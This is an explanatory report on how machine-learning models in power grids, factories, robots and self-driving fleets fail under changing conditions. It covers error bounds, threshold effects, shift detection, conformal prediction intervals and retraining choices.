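Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, and thousands of successful crossings would have made the system look ready. A simulation of several hundred cars sharing a limited staff might have revealed it, but only if the simulation included a blackout across a third of the city. An earthquake would be harder to handle, because it could cut power and mobile service and block roads within the same minute. The city has asked the Commission to require emergency plans that match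 the size of each operator's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

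## Why some systems decline gradually and others collapse

The size of a model's error does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. PJM's forecast was about 7% too low during an emergency on its grid. An etching model's error rose more than sevenfold but had no effect, because researchers ran the model on old records. The table compares one main episode or test from each of the six cases.

| Case | What shifted | How error grew | What followed | How people noticed | How it ended |
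|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's forecast during Elliott (operation) | Severe cold, combined with a holiday | To about 7% of demand within a day | Less spare capacity while power stations failed | Demand overtook the forecast | Later forecasts caught up; PJM took emergency measures |
| Learned power schedules (benchmark) | Heavier loads, full lines, new limits | From 0.7% to 78% for a plain DC network, with no tests in between | Overloaded lines in simulation | Comparison with a conventional solver | Projection restored usable schedules |
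| Etching estimates (production records) | True values jumped to a new level | By about as much as the jump | Nothing, as the model controlled nothing | Measurements of later wafers | A running correction removed most of the added error |
| Reactor forecasts (laboratory loop) | New equipment; an unfamiliar schedule | From 2.9 to 7.1 on a mixed scale | No reported effect on the loop | Later sensor readings | Retraining cut the error by 19% |
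| Robot policies (simulation) | Camera, starting pose, light, wording | Step by step within a task | Success fell from over 90% to below 20% in the worst cases | The simulator's check on each task | Training on altered scenes recovered much of the loss |
| Waymo's cars (operation) | Many cars met dark signals at once | Requests outran the remote staff, by Waymo's account | 1,593 stops, some in the way of emergency crews | A surge in requests; reports from the city | Waymo suspended service; most cars drove on by themselves |

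Only two of these cases happened in operation, and in both, much of the harm came from outside the model, through failed power stations or a shortage of remote staff. The other four measured how wrong a model can be but did not test how a working plant would have coped with the error.

### What theory promises

Under some conditions, mathematics does guarantee a gradual decline. Let the loss be the penalty for a model's error on one example. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L for each unit by which the example changes, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Then

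|average loss in use − average loss in training| ≤ L × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of sand, W would be the smallest average distance over which someone had to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. Moving a grain by one unit changes its loss by at most L, so moving the whole pile changes the average loss by at most L × W. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives a formal proof.

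The heating example shows how the bound works. In the town with backup heaters, the forecast is exact down to −5 °C, apart from random scatter, and falls short by a further 60 MW for each degree below that, so L is 60 MW per degree. If every evening becomes 10 °C colder, W is 10 °C and the average error can rise by at most 600 MW. If the evenings used to be spread evenly between 0 and 15 °C and are now spread evenly between −10 and 5 °C, the average error rises by only 50 MW, because two thirds of the evenings are still warmer than −5 °C.

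The company could not have calculated this bound in advance, because L is the steepest slope over all the conditions that may occur, including unobserved ones, and the company had no records from below 0 °C. Within the recorded range the error does not change with temperature, so an engineer who estimated L from the records would have put it near zero. W can also be impossible to calculate in advance when there is concept shift. For example, when households install heat pumps, the temperatures may stay the same while demand changes. W then has to include the change in demand, which the company can't measure until it has new demand records.

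Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for classifiers that choose between two answers. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of readings grows, it is

error in use ≤ error in training + ½d + λ

Here d measures how different the new inputs are from the old ones, in ways the type of classifier in question can distinguish. Any two classifiers of that type disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The largest gap between those shares, over all such pairs, is ½d. Engineers can estimate d from readings without knowing the correct answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under the old and new conditions that any single classifier of that type can achieve. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which engineers usually lack.

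Suppose a fault detector is wrong on 2% of readings at the plant where it was trained, and ½d for a second plant is 5%. If λ is 1%, the detector will be wrong on at most 8% of readings at the second plant. If λ is 40%, the limit is 47%. The unlabelled readings from the second plant could be identical in both cases, so engineers cannot use them to determine which limit applies.

Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case. One of their examples is moving a spam filter to a new user, since people mostly agree on what counts as spam. A small λ is a less safe assumption in a plant, where a new part can change which readings indicate a fault. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaces d with the Wasserstein distance, but its bound still contains λ.

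### Why neither bound prevents collapse

Both bounds limit the average error, which can be low even when a few errors are very large. In the colder winter above, the average error was 50 MW, but the error was zero on most evenings and reached 300 MW on the coldest. If the company keeps 250 MW in reserve, homes lose power on about one evening in 18, even though the average error is only a fifth of the reserve.

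The bounds also apply to the model's error, but residents care whether they have power. An engineer could instead score each evening as 1 if homes lose power and 0 if they don't. That score jumps when the shortfall passes 250 MW, so no finite L describes it. A variant of the first bound still works, but it depends on the share of probability that has to move, regardless of how far. Two thirds of the new evenings are colder than any old one, so this variant guarantees only that the probability of a power cut rises by no more than 67 percentage points.

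L may be finite but large. The theorem holds for a model whose error grows by 1,000 MW per degree as well as for one whose error grows by 1 MW per degree. Both bounds also treat the operating conditions as given, but in a closed loop the model's errors help create those conditions.

### How a threshold turns a small bias into a shortage

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines brittleness as a rapid fall in performance beyond a system's limits. He applies the term to whole systems, including their staff and spare capacity. A system can be brittle even if its model gets worse only gradually, because spare capacity hides small errors until it runs out.

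Suppose a grid operator's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% of demand, and its reserves cover errors of up to 6%. If the forecasts are right on average, the reserves fall short only when demand is more than three standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 0.14%. If a shift in conditions makes the forecasts 4% too low on average, any error more than one standard deviation above that average exceeds the reserves. The probability of a shortfall rises to about 16%, over a hundred times as high.

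| Average amount by which forecasts are too low | Average size of error | Probability of a shortfall | Expected shortfalls in 365 daily peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 0.14% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.62% | 2 |
| 2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8 |
| 3% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 24 |
| 4% | 4.0% | 16% | 58 |

The average error grows two and a half times, from 1.6% to 4.0%, while shortfalls go from one every two years to more than one a week. An operator that watched only the average error would see a moderate loss of accuracy and miss the rise in shortfalls. Real forecasts probably produce extreme errors more often than a normal curve predicts. If so, the starting shortfall rate is higher than 0.14%, and the relative increase would be smaller, though still large.

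Thresholds can be legal as well as physical. If the error in an estimate grows slightly, it can push an accurate safety sensor past the NRC's limit, and the plant must then declare the sensor inoperable.

### Other causes of collapse

A power schedule can also fail when a different set of limits starts to bind, as in the two-plant grid. In that example, the schedule's error grew by only 1 MW for each extra megawatt of load. A sudden change comes later, if protection equipment disconnects the overloaded line and its power moves to other lines that are nearly full. Using a larger neural network does not reliably prevent these failures. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of their AC networks, one with four layers of 512 units was less accurate than one with layers of 128 units, although it took nearly five times as much computing. More training data generally improved accuracy but did not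 consistently reduce violations of the limits.

In a closed loop, the outcome depends on how much of each error the system corrects before it makes the next one. A simple model is

next error = g × current error + d

where g is the share of the error that remains after correction and d is the new error added at each step. If g is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − g). Suppose a robot adds 1 mm of error per step. With g at 0.8 the error settles at 5 mm, with 0.9 at 10 mm and with 0.98 at 50 mm. At 1 or above it grows until the gripper misses the part. A moved camera that slightly weakens the robot's corrections can therefore turn a harmless error into a failed task, which is one way for the compounding errors of robot policies to begin.

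A fallback that many units share can run out when many of them need it at once. Suppose 100 machines share five technicians, and each machine has a 1% chance of needing one in a given hour. If the faults are independent, more than five machines need help in about 0.05% of hours. If a heatwave raises each machine's chance to 10%, that share rises to about 94% of hours. The need for help has risen tenfold, but the probability of a shortage has risen more than a thousandfold. Waymo's account of its overloaded queue describes the same problem.

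People can often prevent these failures by acting early, but unwarranted confidence makes them act later. Most of the models in the six cases give answers in the same form whether or not the input resembles their training data. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM corrected its forecast for Friday too late to start some of the slower power stations. Woods argues that people are easily overconfident about a system's limits, and that most systems are more brittle than those responsible for them realise.

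### When more operators use AI

The spread of AI can also cause a shift. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for RAND, a US research organisation. They adapted a game in which some operators generate power and others, called load aggregators, supply it to consumers. Each operator tries to increase its own payoff, but all are penalised if total supply and demand do not match.

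At each turn the program picks one operator at random and lets it choose a new level of output or load. The probability of each action is proportional to

exp(T × payoff)

where a higher T makes the operator more likely to choose the best action. Any action remains possible, so an operator occasionally makes a very poor choice. Operators "with AI" could choose from all feasible actions. Those without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran the game 50 times for each of seven mixtures of operators, with 1,000 turns per run.

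The grid's overall welfare, or combined payoff, climbed towards its maximum when there were few AI operators. It climbed faster with more of them, but a growing number of runs then slid to a much lower level. The paper is inconsistent about how many AI operators it took for these declines to begin. Its text describes stable results with six of each type, but cites a graph of the results with three.

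An operator with a narrow range of choices can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can usually offset. An operator with the full range sometimes makes a large mistake, and the next operator may be the wrong type to correct it, may have too narrow a range to do so, or may make a mistake of its own. In a version where every operator had the full range, no run that settled at the lower level recovered.

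Restricting every operator to nearby actions made the runs stable, but they settled about 60 times as far below the maximum as runs with one or three AI operators of each type. Tapia and colleagues suggest that allowing a wider but still limited range of actions might give better results.

RAND makes stronger claims in its popular account of this work than in the working paper. The popular account describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid", but the model cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, and it contains no trained AI system. In the key experiment, "AI" means a wider choice of actions, and a person with the same choice and the same tendency to make occasional mistakes would have had the same effect. Tapia and colleagues also separately tested faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best action, and none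 of these caused the decline. They did not test operators with both a wide choice of actions and better judgement, the combination a company buying such a system would hope for. They could not fully reproduce the results of the original game, and they present their findings as suggestions for further research.

The simulations illustrate how a successful trial can mislead. An operator that adopts AI early deals mostly with cautious neighbours. As the neighbours adopt it too, their larger moves change the conditions for every operator, even one whose own software stays the same. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a more dramatic scenario, in which AI agents on a grid develop their own signals and a local disturbance spreads into a blackout. The scenario is based on theory, with no measurements of how likely it is.

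### Did the graph networks fail abruptly?

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, claim to have measured abrupt failure in graph neural networks. They generated artificial graphs in which each point had six input values and an outcome that was nearly a weighted sum of them. They trained the networks on a graph of 500 points, then tested them on 200 points whose inputs had shifted by about five standard deviations and had a different spread. The relation between inputs and outcome stayed the same, so this was covariate shift.

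The mean squared error of all four networks rose by a factor of 48 to 316, and the correlation between predictions and outcomes fell by 73% to 89%. Squaring exaggerates the increase in error. In the original units, the typical error became about 7 to 18 times as large.

Yan and colleagues write that distribution shift "abruptly undermines" the inputs on which the model relies, but their experiment compares only no shift with an extreme one. For the smaller of their two graph convolutional networks, the typical error rose from about 1.7 to 26. Those two measurements are consistent with the error growing by roughly five for each standard deviation of shift, or staying near 1.7 until the fourth and then jumping. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not report intermediate levels but describe this as a slight constraint, even though the claim of abruptness cannot be supported without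 them.

The "phase transition" in the title refers to a different experiment, in which the researchers added errors to the training outcomes. In the abstract, they describe a sharp deterioration after about half the outcomes had been corrupted, but in the results section they call the change gradual. For the strongest errors, they report a mean squared error of 3.65 with 30% of outcomes corrupted, 4.69 with 40%, 5.02 with 50% and 5.23 with 60%. The largest of these increases, from 30% to 40%, comes before the supposed transition and is no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

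Tests at several levels of shift are more informative than tests at one. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) tested detectors of disturbed radio signals at four levels and measured the loss in AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen disturbed signal above a normal one. The average loss was 0.002 under the mildest shift, then 0.010, 0.019 and 0.064 as the shift increased. The decline sped up without a sudden break, although some detectors declined much faster than others that had scored similarly under familiar conditions.

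Testing at more levels of severity helps only if each level is harder than the last. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for language models, offers several ways to control the severity of a shift, and with some of them performance fell steadily as severity increased. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the influence of one input, however, a larger change did not reliably cause a larger loss, probably because it also altered the influence of other inputs. Plotting performance against such a setting could show a false jump or hide a real one.

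### Whether pass-or-fail scores create the collapse

A sceptic could object that collapse is partly an artefact of how performance is scored. There was a similar argument about "emergent abilities", tasks that language models seem to master suddenly as they grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that discontinuous or nonlinear measures make abilities seem to emerge, while continuous or linear ones show smooth, predictable change. If a model scores a point only when it gets every digit of a long sum right, its score can jump while its accuracy on each digit improves slowly.

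The mathematical core of this argument is sound. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score can jump from 0 to 1 even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. But this does not show that the score causes every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. All three began to improve at about the same point in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that had learned to add still fell into separate good and bad groups when measured with a continuous score.

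The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the test for emergence used by Schaeffer and his co-authors can miss a real jump. For example, it would not have detected emergence in four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

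The objection has some force against the robot benchmarks, which score each run only as done or failed. A measure of how close the robot came might show a gentler decline. The objection is weaker when the threshold is a real operating limit. For example, a grid's reserve can cover only so much forecast error, however the forecasts are scored.

In the reserve example, unmet demand is a continuous quantity with no pass mark, yet a small change in forecast bias still increases it greatly. When the forecasts go from unbiased to 4% too low, average unmet demand at the daily peak rises from about 0.0008% to 0.17% of demand, more than 200 times as much. The curve has no break, but it rises even faster than the probability of a shortfall, because shortfalls become larger as well as more frequent. The average wait in the queue example is also continuous, and it grows without limit as requests approach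 the staff's capacity.

### Conventional controllers and people can be brittle too

Another objection is that AI deserves no special blame, because every controller has limits. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C until its heater reaches full power, after which the room cools as the outside temperature drops further. Woods calls the point where a system has used up its capacity to respond saturation. He regards such limits as unavoidable because resources are finite and conditions change.

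Organisations also reach their limits, and Woods describes three ways they can fail: they exhaust their capacity to respond as problems multiply, their departments work against one another, or they stick to methods that no longer suit the situation. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example of the third, because managers under pressure to keep to their plans discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent hospitals new guidance several times a day in early 2020. Hospital systems struggled to keep up, even though their emergency rooms were used to rapid change.

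So having a limit does not by itself count against a learned model. A fair comparison would expose the learned and conventional systems to the same shift, and the few available results are mixed. On the congested test grid, a conventional solver kept finding good schedules because it received the new limits. In grid protection tests, a simple current threshold far outperformed a learned fault detector on one grid, but several neural networks beat the threshold on another.

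The limits of learned models seem harder to find. An engineer can read a simple relay's threshold from its settings, and knows that a thermostat's heater has a maximum power. A neural network's limits depend on its training data and what it learned from that data, and an engineer can't read them from a setting. A company can also install the same network in thousands of machines, which will then tend to fail under the same conditions.

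People have an advantage that Woods calls graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch a system's performance when a surprise pushes it past its usual limits. An emergency room does this after a mass accident by changing its priorities and bringing in more resources. Skilled staff do the same on a smaller scale every day by anticipating bottlenecks and filling gaps, and Woods warns that managers easily overlook this work because it succeeds. A company that automates a control room may see months of good results, cut the staff who seemed idle, and discover in the next unusual storm that those staff had kept small errors from growing.

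## Detecting a shift and retraining for it

Staff can compensate for a model's errors only if they notice that conditions have changed. A monitoring program can help by comparing recent inputs with the training data, tracking the model's errors as outcomes arrive, or checking each input before the model uses it. Each method misses some kinds of shift. Once staff notice a shift, they have to decide which data to retrain on.

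### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of readings. For every value x, it takes the share of training readings at or below x and the share of recent readings at or below x. The test statistic D is the largest gap between those shares:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose the electricity company in the heating example trained its line on 150 evenings spread evenly between 0 and 15 °C, and the latest 30 evenings were spread evenly between −5 and 10 °C. A third of the recent evenings were at or below 0 °C, compared with almost none of the training evenings, so D is about 0.33. If both sets came from the same distribution, D would exceed

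1.36 × √((150 + 30) / (150 × 30)) = 0.27

only about 5% of the time, so the test signals a shift. With ten recent evenings the limit would be 0.44, and the same pattern would pass. The formula also assumes that the evenings are independent. Cold evenings come in spells, so in practice the test will raise more false alarms than 5%.

An input test can also detect label shift. In the earlier bearing example, the bad batch would raise the share of strong vibration readings from 5.9% to 13.5%. But no input test can detect a pure concept shift, like the one caused by the new heat pumps, because such a shift leaves P(x) unchanged.

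### Tracking the model's errors

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up a model's errors so that a small but persistent bias becomes visible. Let e_t be the amount by which demand exceeded the forecast on evening t. The sum starts at zero, and each evening the program calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k stops ordinary scatter from building up in S. A second chart with the signs reversed would detect forecasts that are too high.

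In the heating example, the scatter has a standard deviation of about 20 MW, so the company might set k to 10 MW and h to 100 MW. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 evenings. If the first heat pumps then push demand 40 MW above the forecast, S rises by 30 MW each evening, ignoring the scatter, and the alarm sounds on the fourth evening, when S reaches 120 MW.

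This method can detect concept shift, but only once outcomes are known. They took up to three days to arrive in the etching plant and may never arrive for a fault detector. Errors from a mild autumn also don't show how the model will perform in severe cold. When the alarm sounds, it doesn't identify the cause, since a faulty thermometer and new heat pumps can produce the same errors.

### Checking one input at a time

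Out-of-distribution detection can flag a single unfamiliar input before the model acts on it. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how inputs usually vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new set of readings, μ is the average of the training readings and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two inputs with correlation r, if z₁ and z₂ are their distances from average in standard deviations, this becomes

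d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a motor's current and torque have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is 2.4. If the current is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the torque is 1.5 below, d² is 45. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, about 99% of them have a d² below 9.2. The program therefore flags the second pair, although neither value is unusual on its own.

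The next table shows how the three methods would respond to earlier examples.

| Change | Comparing recent inputs | Tracking errors | Checking single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much colder evenings | Detects it after some weeks | Detects it if errors grow | Can flag the first very cold evening |
| New heat pumps | Misses it | Detects it after some evenings | Misses it |
| More bearing faults, same symptoms | Detects it with enough readings | Detects it only if someone inspects the machines | Misses it, because each reading looks familiar |

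The 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues covers many more detectors. It sorts them by the stage of development at which engineers can use them, and also into filters and wrappers. A filter uses the model itself, for example by treating low confidence as a warning. This takes little extra computing, but the filter's performance depends on the model's. A wrapper is a separate program that checks the model independently, which takes more computing.

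One comparison cited in the review found that no detector excelled on every dataset and model, although the simplest method, based on the model's highest class probability, did best overall. Another study tested 20 detectors and found that they performed worse when their training data contained wrong labels. Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar objects that share the texture or shape of familiar ones.

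Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing, because a system can handle a new situation safely and fail in a familiar one. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety, since the 1% it gets wrong can include serious hazards. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

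### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

A grid operator needs to know whether new conditions make the grid unstable, and detecting that they are unusual isn't enough to tell. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Learning to Test*. It uses only the new operating conditions, so the operator doesn't have to simulate how the grid would respond to each one.

The researchers train a neural network on past cases with known outcomes. It compresses each set of conditions into a few numbers, which other parts of the network use to help reconstruct how the system moved. Training penalizes errors more heavily if they understate a dangerous movement, and it pushes the compressed numbers to spread evenly over a fixed range. The program then measures how far the numbers for a batch of new conditions lie from those for a reference mixture of stable and unstable cases.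 It raises an alarm if this distance is larger than it is for about 90% of comparable safe batches.

The method was tested on 12,852 simulated cases from a standard 39-bus grid. The safety limit allowed up to 5% of cases to be unstable, and the target false alarm rate was 10%. The table compares results for batches with no unstable cases and batches in which 20% of cases were unstable.

| Method | Alarms with no unstable cases | Alarms missed with 20% unstable |
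|---|---|---|
| Comparison of raw inputs | 1% | 18% |
| Classifier that predicts stability | 100% | 0% |
| Reconstruction without the even spread | 11% | 0% |
| Full method | 10% | 1% |

On two simpler simulated systems, a weight on a spring and a pendulum, comparing the raw inputs raised an alarm for every harmless shift. The full method raised an alarm for 14% of harmless shifts on the spring and 13% on the pendulum, and it missed at most 2% of the harmful shifts in the main comparison. On the grid, however, the version without the even spread did just as well as the full method, so that test does not show that the full design is needed.

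The method assumes that a shift changes the proportions of stable and unstable cases but leaves the distribution of compressed numbers within each group the same. The grid test met this assumption because the researchers changed only the share of unstable cases. A real grid with new lines or generators could easily break it. Zheng and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, using two systems that produce identical past data but fall on opposite sides of the safety limit, like the two towns in the heating example. Zheng and colleagues still regard counting the unstable cases as the reference method when an operator has the resources to simulate the new cases.

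### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if real shifts are rare. Suppose it checks a system every hour of the year, detects 90% of the hours with a real shift and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These figures are invented.)

| Hours with a real shift, out of 8,760 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
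|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 88 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 87 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 78 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If only ten hours a year are unusual, about ten in eleven alarms are false. Operators may start to ignore them, as with the steel mill's false alarms after product changes. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms in the first row to about half.

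Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding avoids many false alarms if they occur independently, but they often don't, because an unusual but harmless condition can set off alarms all day. Waiting also delays the response, which matters more for a robot about to drop a part than for a demand forecast that is slowly drifting.

### Prediction intervals with a guarantee

A program can report how uncertain each forecast is instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction turns the forecasts of almost any model into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate.

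Suppose the electricity company sets aside 99 evenings that it did not use for training. It calculates the size of the forecast error on each, sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 33 MW. Its interval for the next evening is the forecast plus or minus 33 MW. If the next evening is exchangeable with the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The calculation does not require a particular error distribution or type of model.

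Exchangeability means that any order of the data is equally likely. A random shuffle of evenings from one winter would satisfy it, but next winter's evenings may not. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives seasons, trends and the similarity between consecutive days as reasons weather data violate it. In the town with backup heaters, demand at −10 °C is 300 MW above the forecast, far outside an interval of 33 MW.

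The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it applies to the average over all evenings. Coverage can be too low in one group of cases and too high in another, as *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) explains. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) found this in renewable power forecasts with a coverage target of 80%. Coverage from the standard methods was well off target in the early morning and evening, and the paper's method corrected most of the problem by adapting the intervals to conditions.

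### Adjusting the intervals as conditions change

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by letting the interval respond to its own misses. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and let α_t be the rate the program uses to set the width at time t. After each outcome, the program updates

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

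where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the program reacts. With the value of 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a success raises it by 0.0005.

They proved that, whatever the data, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

For a year of 8,760 hourly forecasts with a target miss rate of 10%, this is 2.1 percentage points. In tests on stock market volatility, the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage, while the coverage of fixed intervals moved far from 90%, for example during the 2008 financial crisis. The main results show four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all 12.

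Long-run coverage is a poor guide to performance in any particular month. A 90% success rate over a year of hourly forecasts allows 876 misses. January has only 744 hours, so a forecaster could miss every hour of an exceptionally cold January, miss another 132 hours during the rest of the year and still reach 90%.

The adaptive rule prevents such a long run. If α_t starts the month at 0.1, it falls below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the program then gives an infinite interval, which always contains the outcome but is useless to the operator. By this calculation, the month can contain at most 95 misses, but nearly a full day of them could come at the start of a storm. The calculation also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Outcomes take longer to arrive for day-ahead forecasts, so even more misses could occur before the first correction.

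Infinite intervals occur in practice too. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods on 2,000 half-hours of electricity demand in New South Wales. All six covered between 93% and 95% of outcomes, but the longest run of misses for each ranged from one half-hour to seven. One method, DtACI, which tunes its own step size, had an infinite average interval width, although its median width was about the same as the others'.

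These methods still improve on doing nothing. For European electricity prices, an earlier study cited in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) used feedback control to raise coverage from about 74% to the target of 80%. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) reports that online correction improved overall coverage for several AI weather models. Coverage of extreme temperatures also improved but remained imperfect, and coverage of extreme rain and snow barely changed. When extremes are rare, the correction has few examples of them to learn from.

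### A robot failure monitor that keeps learning

Robots produce outcomes often, because every run ends in success or failure. Jadhav and colleagues used these outcomes to keep a failure monitor up to date. The monitor reads the internal activity of a robot's control policy and gives a risk score at each decision. After every run, their method refits only the 130 weights in the last layer of the monitor's neural network to match the outcomes so far. A penalty keeps these weights near their original values until enough outcomes have accumulated.

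The researchers tested the monitor on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four policies, with unannounced switches of task or policy version. They measured how often a failed run received a higher peak risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Score after a switch |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 0.536 |
| Reset when a drift test signals a change | 0.543 |
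| Reset at the exact moment of the switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained every 20 runs on all past runs | 0.625 |
| Last layer refitted after every run | 0.656 |

The gain took time to appear. During the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and unchanged monitors both scored 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 the refitted monitor scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51. In simulation, refitting improved the score in four of five test suites, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. The drift test often triggered too late, and resetting the monitor discarded useful information.

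Before any switch, the refitted monitor also did worse than the unchanged one, scoring 0.56 against 0.62. A score of 0.656 is modest, since a failed run would still rank below a successful one about a third of the time. The researchers replayed recordings instead of running the monitor on a working robot, and they had too little real data to measure its false alarm rate. In simulation, the monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to its 10% target, but in 19% to 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

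### How much of the past to keep

Choosing a training window involves a dilemma. A short window forgets rare events, and a long one lags behind changes. Suppose the electricity company corrects its forecast by adding the average error from the last N evenings. Demand is rising by 0.1 MW per evening relative to the forecast, and the daily scatter is still 20 MW. The typical error in the correction is approximately

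√(20²/N + (0.1 × N/2)²)

The first term shrinks as the average includes more evenings, and the second grows because those evenings are older.

| Evenings in the window | Error from scatter (MW) | Error from lag (MW) | Combined error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 43 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The best window for this drift is about six weeks, but a demand model trained on six weeks of autumn evenings would have no data on January. When Winter Storm Elliott arrived, even the three-year window PJM used contained none of PJM's ten highest winter peaks. If severe cold occurs in one winter out of five, independently each year, the chance that a window includes such a winter is 49% for three years and 89% for ten. However, the older winters in a ten-year window may predate changes in customers' heating.

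One compromise is to learn the general relation from a long record and use recent errors to correct its level, as the GRAPE method did for etching. This works if a shift adds the same amount under all conditions, but in the heating example, heat pumps add 200 MW at 5 °C and 500 MW at −10 °C. A correction learned on mild evenings would therefore be 300 MW too small on the coldest one.

Another option is to keep rare events in the training data permanently and give them more weight. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) proposes a model that scores past cases by their similarity to the extreme event it is forecasting, so that the many ordinary days do not outweigh the few relevant ones. The model still needs some relevant cases, and someone must judge whether they are still valid.

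Continuing to train a neural network on recent data alone can also cause catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same parameters for all conditions, so adjusting them to summer demand can erase what it learned about winter. Training on a mixture of old and new data, as Lim and colleagues did with their reactor models, reduces this risk.

### When automatic updates learn a fault as normal

A monitor that updates itself can miss a slowly growing fault. Suppose a bearing's vibration grows by 1% a week, and a monitor raises an alarm when a reading is 20% above the average of the previous ten weeks. The reading stays about 5.6% above that average, because the average rises too. After a year the vibration is 68% higher and the monitor has still not raised an alarm. A monitor with a fixed baseline would have raised one in week 19.

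Jadhav and colleagues found a related problem with their alarm threshold. They adjust it with a version of the Gibbs and Candès rule, set to produce false alarms in 10% of successful runs, and they update it only after successful runs. When they updated it after every run instead, the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged fell from 94% to 29%. The rule was then set to produce alarms in 10% of all runs, but many more than 10% were failing, so it raised the threshold until the monitor missed most failures.

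A program can avoid this mistake only if it has a record of which runs succeeded. Similarly, a self-updating model in a factory or power plant needs an independent check on its data.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Repeated updating can also leave a neural network less able to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Dohare and colleagues is a central study of it. Suggested causes include units that stop responding to any input and parameters that grow too large. Proposed remedies include resetting little-used units and penalising large parameters.

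Most early tests switched abruptly from one task to another. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, examined whether the abruptness was part of the problem. In one test, a small network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then a new set of labels, and so on. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 sets. When the labels changed in small steps, the network kept most of its ability to learn, and it lost less when the steps were smaller.

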